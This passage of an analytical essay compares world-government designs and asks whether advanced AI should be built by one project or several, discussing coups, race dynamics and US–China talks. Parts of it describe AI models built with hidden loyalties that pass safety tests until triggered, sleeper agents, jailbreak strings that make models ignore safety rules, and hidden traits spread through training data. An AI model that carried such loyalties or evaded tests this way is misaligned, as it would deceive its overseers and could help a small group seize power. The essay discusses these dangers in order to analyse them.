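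Massachusetts passed a law in 2006 that extended health insurance to nearly all its residents. Benjamin Sommers, Sharon Long and Katherine Baicker later compared Massachusetts counties with similar ones in other states. They found that the death rate among adults under 65 fell by 2.9 per cent relative to the comparison group, or about one fewer death a year for every 830 adults who gained insurance. Congress used the Massachusetts law as a model for its national reform in 2010. If the whole country had adopted the policy at once, the researchers would have had no comparison group.

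Kansas tried a less successful experiment in 2012, when it cut its income taxes sharply and its governor promised rapid growth. The growth did not come, the state ran short of money, and in 2017 the legislature reversed most of the cuts over his veto. The experiment lasted five years and affected fewer than three million people.

States don't always copy what works, though. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim traced the spread of about 700 US state policies since the 1950s. In the earlier decades, states tended to copy their neighbours, but since about 2000 the best predictor of whether one state copies another has been whether the same party runs both. A state may therefore keep a failing policy because the neighbour with a better one is run by the other party. The same could easily happen between the regions of a singleton.

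### Experiments in Chinese provinces

China's experiments are closer to what a powerful singleton might allow, because one party decides which of them may continue. In 1961, after the great famine, the party leader of Anhui province let households farm their own plots and keep part of the harvest. Most of the province soon took up the system. Mao disapproved, the leader lost his post, and in 1962 Anhui went back to collective farming.

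In late 1978, two years after Mao's death, eighteen families in the Anhui village of Xiaogang secretly divided up their land in much the same way. This time the provincial leader protected them and the centre eventually gave in. The share of China's production teams that farmed by household rose from 1 per cent in 1979 to 45 per cent in 1981 and 98 per cent in 1983. Crop output grew by about 42 per cent between 1978 and 1984. The economist Justin Yifu Lin attributed nearly half of this growth to household farming, and much of the rest to fertiliser.

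The same province tried the same idea both times, but sixteen years passed before Beijing's attitude changed and the policy could continue. A neighbouring state would not have needed Mao's permission to continue it.

Provincial leaders also had a personal reason to compete. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that between 1979 and 1995 the party was more likely to promote leaders whose provinces grew fast, although other scholars think connections counted for more. In a contest like this, the centre rewards whatever it measures, so no provincial leader could expect promotion for holding free elections. Leaders could also gain by exaggerating their results, and Liaoning province admitted in 2017 that it had inflated its fiscal figures for several years.

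Even an honest central government can learn the wrong lesson from its own experiments. Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected records of more than 600 policy experiments that China had run since 1980. In over 80 per cent of them, the test sites were more developed than the average locality. Ambitious officials also put in extra effort and money to make the tests succeed, and the central government did not fully allow for either bias when it extended the policies nationwide. A foreign country's prosperity is better evidence in this respect, because the government's own officials, whose careers depend on how its experiments turn out, did not choose that country or fund its success.

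### Kant's federation of free states

China and the United States both have a strong centre. Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposed an international order without one. Every state would have a republican constitution, which for Kant meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He argued that citizens would be slow to start a war they had to fight in and pay for, whereas a king can go to war without giving up any of his comforts. These republics would join a league that protected each member's freedom but could not make laws for them. Kant hoped the league would form around one powerful republic and gradually spread.

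The league would keep most of the corrective processes that Bostrom lists. The main exception is intervention, because Kant forbade states to interfere by force in each other's constitutions. He thought the evils a lawless people had brought on itself should serve as a warning to others. The league would give emigrants only limited help. Foreigners would have a right to visit but not to settle, although a state could not turn them away if that would mean their destruction.

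Kant also thought competition produced a better kind of peace. In his view, a despot keeps the peace by draining everyone's energy, while a federation would keep it through a lively rivalry between peoples. He expected differences of language and religion to keep those peoples separate, so that no ruler could easily absorb them all.

The league's obvious weakness, as Kant knew, is that it cannot make anyone obey. He thought states ought in theory to form a world republic, but since they refused, he settled for what he called a "negative surrogate", an alliance in constant danger of breaking down. The League of Nations had much the same problem. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League eventually condemned the conquest, but Japan kept Manchuria and left the League.

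A defender of Kant could answer that Japan was hardly the kind of republic he had in mind, and that established democracies have very rarely fought each other. But Kant's argument depends on voters who fear war, and a weapon that made a first strike safe would remove much of that fear. The historian Campbell Craig points out in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that Kant also wrote before any war could have killed everyone. An alliance that usually prevents war was more adequate in 1795 than it is now.

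### Deudney's mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for an order between a league that cannot enforce its rules and a state that can enforce anything. He calls it "negarchy", as distinct from anarchy, where nobody has authority, and hierarchy, where some people rule over others. Members of a negarchy can stop one another from doing certain things, but none can command the rest. In a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, Takashi Inoguchi (2008) explains that such restraints may come from geography, as when mountains keep two armies apart, or from institutions built for the purpose.

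Deudney's example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American union between 1787 and 1861. It had a president, a congress and courts, but no monopoly of legitimate force, because the states had their own militias. But the states had too little independence to count as a system of rival states. Laws needed the consent of several bodies, including a Senate where the smallest state had as many votes as the largest, so the support of a bare majority of the population was not enough on its own to pass them.

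Deudney would apply the same principle to nuclear weapons. According to Luis Cabrera, who interviewed him, a global agency could hold part of the launch codes, so that neither the agency nor a national government could launch a missile alone. Suppose each has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly agreeing to a launch during a crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly agree is 1 in 10,000. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to answer a real attack, the chance that at least one refuses is almost 10 per cent. A government that relies on its weapons for deterrence may find this unacceptable.

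Codes are also a weaker restraint than they look. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had warheads on its territory but Moscow controlled their use, and many experts believed that Ukraine could eventually have bypassed those controls. A state that kept its missiles might likewise bypass a global agency's controls.

In the American example, eleven states left the union in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed at least 620,000 soldiers. The constitution's restraints had also protected slavery, since the federal government could not abolish it in states that wanted to keep it. By 1860 those states held about four million people in slavery. Vetoes that protect regions from oppression by a central government can also prevent that government from helping people whom a region oppresses.

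Inoguchi mainly objects that Deudney doesn't make clear how people could achieve world government, particularly without the violence and rigid hierarchy that his theory aims to avoid. Others doubt that the government he proposes would be safe enough. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts Deudney with a "Weberian" school, named after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. This school holds that only an authoritative world state can reliably prevent nuclear war.

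### An authority with only a few powers

A world state could have a monopoly on the most dangerous weapons and few other powers. In 1946 Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and the following year the United World Federalists proposed that the United Nations become a federation with power over armaments. More recently, the political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state could leave culture, economic policy and local politics alone. It could even let countries keep their armies, provided it could command a collective response to threats. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would divide authority by subject, with states making the final decisions on some matters and a central body on others.

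Some later writers ask for even less. Deudney notes in *Nuclear one-worldisms, planetary vulnerability, whole earth security* that early thinkers in this tradition believed nuclear weapons made a world state necessary, while recent ones call for deep arms control and the abolition of nuclear weapons.

A minimal authority might inspect weapons plants and laboratories that handle deadly germs, and leave taxes, schools and religion to the regions. One region could then try high taxes and another low ones, and people could compare the results. In everyday matters, regions could still overtake one another, lose people to emigration, and learn from each other's technology and example. The authority would also have fewer officials who could be corrupted and less money to waste.

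But a short list of powers tends to grow. The American constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce between states. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, sowed about 23 acres of wheat when his federal quota allowed 11, and argued that he used the extra wheat on his own farm. In 1942 the Supreme Court upheld his fine because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national price. A world authority could use similar reasoning to extend its control from germ laboratories to the universities that train biologists, and then to what the students read, and it might be right about the danger each time.

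Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces only a few background conditions. Such a machine might not try to expand its powers, but that would help only if its makers had given it the right conditions. Nobody could overrule it if it misinterpreted what "security" required, even though a region could still change a bad school policy by itself.

A minimal authority might also be too limited to help people under a terrible regional government. If a future Khmer Rouge took over one region and kept no forbidden weapons, the inspectors would have no power to stop the killing. The authority could also have a duty to guarantee that anyone may leave any region, but another region would have to let them in. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that some cultures and most orthodox religions can survive only with a degree of separation. Completely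 open internal borders could slowly reduce the variety among regions that made moving worthwhile. Citizens who would rather leave than argue need an exit, but communities also need some control over who arrives, and the central authority would have to decide how much.

Setting up even a minimal authority would be hard. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Craig asks what state would trust a world government while other states had atomic bombs or could soon build them.

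### Rights to leave and charters that expire

If a region can leave, the centre has a reason to treat it well, much as a ruler does when his subjects can emigrate. Canada has come close to testing this. In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected a proposal for sovereignty by 50.6 to 49.4 per cent. Three years later, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Quebec could not leave on its own authority, but that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate.

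A constitutional right to secede means little if the central government can ignore it. The Soviet constitution of 1977 gave every republic the right to secede freely. When Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet government cut off its oil, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen civilians in the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania secured its independence that year mainly because the Soviet government was collapsing.

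A right of secession also conflicts with the main purpose of a singleton. If a departing region may build any weapon, rival states return and can start a new arms race. A region could instead leave every common institution except the weapons inspectorate. It would then be free of bad economic policy from the centre but not of an inspectorate that abused its power. A region may also want to leave so that it can oppress some of its own people. The southern American states seceded to preserve slavery, so letting them go would have meant abandoning the people they enslaved.

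An expiring charter puts the burden on those who want the authority to continue, because its powers lapse unless the regions renew them by a fixed date. One proposal for an international project to build AGI includes such a limit. In 1791 Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. The renewal bill failed in 1811, by one vote in the House and by the vice-president's casting vote in the Senate, and the charter lapsed. The bank had no army, and a time limit is harder to enforce against an authority that has one. Roman dictators held office for six months, but Julius Caesar, whose soldiers were loyal to him, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

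The regions might also renew a bad charter because they feared what would follow. Suppose that letting it lapse would start an arms race worth 10 to each region, while a good central authority would be worth 50. If the authority decayed until it was worth 20, the regions would still prefer to keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a term of twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was probably sensible for a treaty that members can leave on three months' notice. But if the regions extended a singleton's charter indefinitely at its first renewal, they would lose the safeguard of an expiry date.

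Expiry works better if a replacement is ready and if the deadline applies to the forces that can coerce people. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep paying soldiers has to keep asking Congress for money. The regions of a singleton could similarly fund its inspectors and troops for short periods, and keep a second inspectorate in training as a replacement.

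### Can the regions restrain the centre?

All these designs depend on the centre restraining itself or on the regions being able to resist it. A centre that can stop an arms race must be able to defeat any region that builds forbidden weapons, so it could also defeat a region that merely elected a government it disliked. In a 1984 treaty, China promised Hong Kong its own legal and economic system for fifty years from 1997. The promised diversity lasted less than half that time. After large protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and the authorities jailed many of the city's opposition politicians.

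Kant thought good institutions could restrain even "a race of devils", if each selfish power had another to oppose it. Suppose the centre of a singleton has 4 units of military strength and each of its ten regions has 1. The centre can defeat any one region that breaks the rules, or any three together, but five could defeat the centre. The centre would be strong enough to stop an arms race but too weak to enslave everybody. This arrangement could still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if the supreme agency was the whole federation, not just the officials at its centre.

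The regions would still have to act together. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of joining the resistance, the chance that at least five of the ten would join would be more than 99 per cent. If each had a 40 per cent chance, it would be only about 37 per cent. A clever centre would attack one region and promise the other nine that they were safe. Very destructive weapons would also change this calculation. A centre with a few warheads could threaten all ten regions at once, and a single region that had hidden some could defy everyone.

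Some federations have kept their powers divided for a long time. The American constitution has been in force since 1789, the Swiss federation dates from 1848 and the Canadian one from 1867. Their central governments have armies that could overpower any one state, canton or province, yet the regions still elect their own governments and pass many of their own laws. This division seems to have lasted mainly because of courts, elections and habit, and a world federation could have all three.

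However, all these federations had foreign rivals. Fear of foreign attack helped persuade the American states to unite, and the Swiss cantons lay between much stronger powers. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online discussion, one participant argues that governments without foreign rivals accumulate corruption, and imagines a world government as a body that coordinates small, fiercely competing states. A commenter objects that the forces that keep American government stable are internal. The other participant replies that an isolated United States would probably break up in the long run, because its states would have less reason to stay together.

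American history does not settle the question. The southern states seceded when no foreign power seriously threatened the country, which fits the idea that outside danger had held it together, but the quarrel over slavery is enough to explain secession. Foreign rivals have also strengthened the central government. Federal spending rose from about 2 per cent of national output before the First World War to over 40 per cent in 1944, and has not fallen below 10 per cent since. In 1942 the government used the war with Japan to justify interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens.

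Craig therefore takes up Deudney's argument that a world government could stay small because it would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse for heavy taxes, conscription and censorship. Enemies at home, like Stalin's "wreckers", might be a less convincing excuse. The absence of rivals probably removes both a cause of centralisation and a restraint on it, and nobody has observed a federation without rivals for long enough to know which matters more.

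Rival states can also restore a federation after its own safeguards have failed. Germany was a federation when Hitler came to power in January 1933. Within about a year he had abolished the state parliaments and put the state governments under Berlin, and no German court or region stopped him. In 1948 the western Allies told the Germans in their occupation zones to write a federal constitution. It came into force the next year and forbids any amendment that would abolish the division into states.

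## Should advanced AI be built by one project or several?

In the designs in the previous section, states create a central authority deliberately. But a singleton could also grow out of a research project that nobody set up as a government. The research organisation Forethought has published a note explaining how the first project to build AGI could come to rule the world, and proposing rules that might make this less dangerous. If the explanation is right, the choice between one AGI project and several is partly a choice between a singleton and a world of rival states.

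### How a project could become a government

Whoever builds an AGI has to decide what instructions it will follow, and who makes the final decision when those instructions are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The board would then control the AGI and all the later systems the AGI helped to build, provided the builders know how to make AI systems obey, which Forethought assumes.

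In a scenario it calls speculative, Forethought imagines that after an intelligence explosion, the board could use the project to automate over 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing a comparable system. The project could still give power away, for instance by publishing its models for anyone to run, but by then nobody could force it to.

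A lead matters more when AI is improving faster. Suppose one project is four months behind another on the same path. The leader's systems are about 26 per cent more capable than its rival's if capability doubles every year, but sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. Monthly doubling may not last long, since training a new model can take months and building a power station takes years. Rivals can also join forces against the leader, as a singleton's regions might unite against a centre stronger than any one of them.

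The risk that a single project becomes a world government also depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. No higher government could take over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed for making chips until the project shared its models. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more military power, might include every country that the chip industry depends on, and would face fewer strong opponents.

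### Six proposals for governing the project

Forethought tentatively makes six proposals, claiming only that the chance of an accidental world government makes each one more attractive. Most would replace a check that rival states now provide, although Forethought does not present them in Bostrom's terms.

Forethought would prefer a government to lead the project, because nobody designed company boards to restrain political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even an effective board would leave control with the largest shareholders. A democratic government has elections and courts, which could remove bad leaders in a world where no foreign army can. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project, probably in a hurry and without consulting its allies.

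The project should also belong to several governments. If one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within, much as neighbouring states can now oppose it from outside. Of the six replacements, this would probably restrain a singleton best, but it also makes one more likely, because a coalition is harder for outsiders to stop.

Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to share power with the whole world. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Because no outsiders could help if the government went bad, members would have to be chosen carefully to compensate.

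Its other argument for a limited membership is weaker. The argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. But most of humankind would still have no vote and, like the people of Hume's distant province, could suffer without the voters noticing.

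The arrangement should be temporary, so that people can design a better one later with the help of AI. Having to replace it would supply some of the pressure to reform that states now feel when rivals overtake them. Forethought cites the precedent of Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964 under interim agreements. In 1973 its members replaced these with permanent agreements that reduced American control. However, the United States could not have used communications satellites to force its partners to keep the old terms, whereas a country that dominated an AGI project might be able to use AGI to do so.

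Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not have far more power per person than large ones. Fixing the shares is meant to preserve a balance of power between the members. Suppose instead that two countries each have 100 million people, votes are allocated by population, and one country starts creating digital citizens. If its population doubles every year, it will have 94 per cent of the votes after four years. Forethought admits that fixed shares could also become very unfair as populations changed.

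Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their independence. Otherwise they might steal the project's models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Independent countries would also give the coalition's citizens somewhere to emigrate to and other societies to compare with their own. But their independence would last only as long as the project kept its promise, because they could no longer defend themselves against it.

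### The case for a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares several competing Western projects with a single merged one. The main attraction of a merger is that it would reduce racing. A company that fears a rival a few weeks behind may release a system before testing it properly, while a project with no Western competitor could spend longer on testing. Each extra project also makes it more likely that somebody builds a dangerous system, just as each extra country makes a reckless decision more likely in the unilateralist's curse.

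The safety benefit of having a single project may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could regulate several projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies look for faults in each other's systems or customers choose the safer product.

A merger might also widen the American lead over China by pooling computing power. That lead could give the US time to slow down during the stage Forethought considers crucial, between human-level AI and systems far beyond it. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to explain a pause.

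Security is another reason to merge. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run a copy without its developer's consent. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start earlier. A very large project might employ so many people in so many buildings that it would be no easier to guard than several small ones.

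### How a single project could make a coup easier

The best argument for several projects is that no small group would control the most powerful systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help such a group seize a country. The group could make the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials openly loyal to one leader, give them a secret loyalty, or keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.

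A secret loyalty could spread in stages. A chief executive could first replace human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He could then order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. If the army then bought robots designed by those successors, the robots would pass every safety test and follow official orders until he told them to disobey.

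Nobody has shown that this would work on such a scale, but researchers have built small "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. A coup also would not require an automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and sometimes a few battalions were enough if they could keep other forces from intervening.

Rival projects would make it harder to stage a coup using AI that is secretly loyal to the plotters, because they employ experts who could recognise the hidden loyalty and would gain by exposing it. With only one project, nobody outside it might understand its systems well enough to check them. Forethought therefore thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single project, although it considers the risk serious with several too. A coup in the country with the best AI could also give the coup's leaders control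 over the rest of the world, in which case no other country could reverse it.

Several developers of advanced AI can restrain each other, but they also give plotters more places to get help. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as more developers acquire powerful hacking tools, fewer people need to cooperate in an attack on important computer systems. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws without human help.

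Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos to find and fix flaws before the public could use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This is encouraging evidence that a temporary lead can help defenders if the leader chooses to share access to its model, as Anthropic did, but a group planning a coup would not share it.

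Forethought concludes in the 2024 note that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks this chance is much higher, and that merging projects would reduce it, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. In a later note, Forethought tentatively favours an international project. The two positions are compatible, since an international project would divide control among governments.

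Some designs lie between a merger and open competition. One project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Governments could also make the leading project sell its rivals slightly older models, trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Each of these designs would need someone able to enforce it, because a monopolist could drop its commitments and still keep its customers, who would have no other supplier.

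### Would several projects really fail separately?

Having several projects could also provide a second chance if the first AGI turned out to be harmful. Other systems might help to contain it, and later developers could learn from the mistake. This depends partly on attack not being much easier than defence. It also depends on the other systems not having the same flaw, and there is good reason to think they might.

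*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Using one company's model to check another's will therefore catch fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

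An attack designed for one AI model can also work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to design strings of text that made those models ignore their safety rules. The same strings often worked on OpenAI and Google models that the researchers could not inspect, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude. Different training can evidently protect a system from a shared attack, though nobody can count on it in advance.

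Hidden traits may spread through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a stronger preference for owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Ten companies that adapted one open model might therefore pass a hidden flaw to one another, while a company that had trained its own model would be safer.

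The projects also share suppliers. Most leading developers use chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, so a war over Taiwan could interrupt nearly all of them at once. The developers' customers depend on the same few systems. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts for an international group of governments, warned that a single flaw could cause simultaneous failures if finance, cybersecurity and defence all relied on a small number of AI systems.

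The danger is greatest in the armed forces. Forethought points out that one project's AI might become so good at weapons design that it produced the designs for most military systems. If it worked in a rush and reused the same software, an attacker who found a few flaws could disable or seize most military robots. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several suppliers. Two suppliers with different methods may be safer than ten that copied the same one, because a shared method can give all ten the same flaws.

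### How close the race is

No developer has recently stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader has held it for about seven weeks.

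Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the lag may be a little worse than the four-month figure suggests.

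The gap between countries is larger than the gap between American companies. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind, and suggests that the gap may be widening.

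A measure based on users' preferences makes the race look much closer. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, by 1,503 to 1,464 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero, but a 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. On everyday questions, voters might hardly notice a difference in ability that would matter a great deal in weapons research.

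These figures make a decisive advantage look unlikely at the current pace, but they do not rule one out. They mostly cover released models, which developers have already used internally for months. If AI began to improve itself quickly, a developer could gain a very large lead in those months that the figures would miss. The lead would also grow if the United States combined its companies into one project, because the nearest competitor would then be a Chinese company several months behind instead of an American one a few weeks behind. If capability doubled every month, a seven-month lead would make the leader's systems 128 times as capable as the competitor's.

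### Attempts to slow down together

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. This is a coordination problem, and some of the people leading AI development have begun to say publicly that they dislike its direction. On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged AI researchers to leave what he called the "default path". The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari went further and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

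President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but his government has begun talking to China about the technology's dangers. In September the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI safety.

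Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this.

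Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI at the summit but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. The Chinese government objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which also reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks together. The leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

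An incident channel between two countries could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its developer's knowledge. It would not slow either country's AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but their combined nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986.

A promise to limit training would do more, but each side would need a way to check it. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, so inspectors could probably find most of them. Finding out what a model trained there has learned is much harder, and a developer can also rent chips in another country. Neither government can easily verify that a human is making the other's military decisions rather than merely approving whatever a machine recommends.
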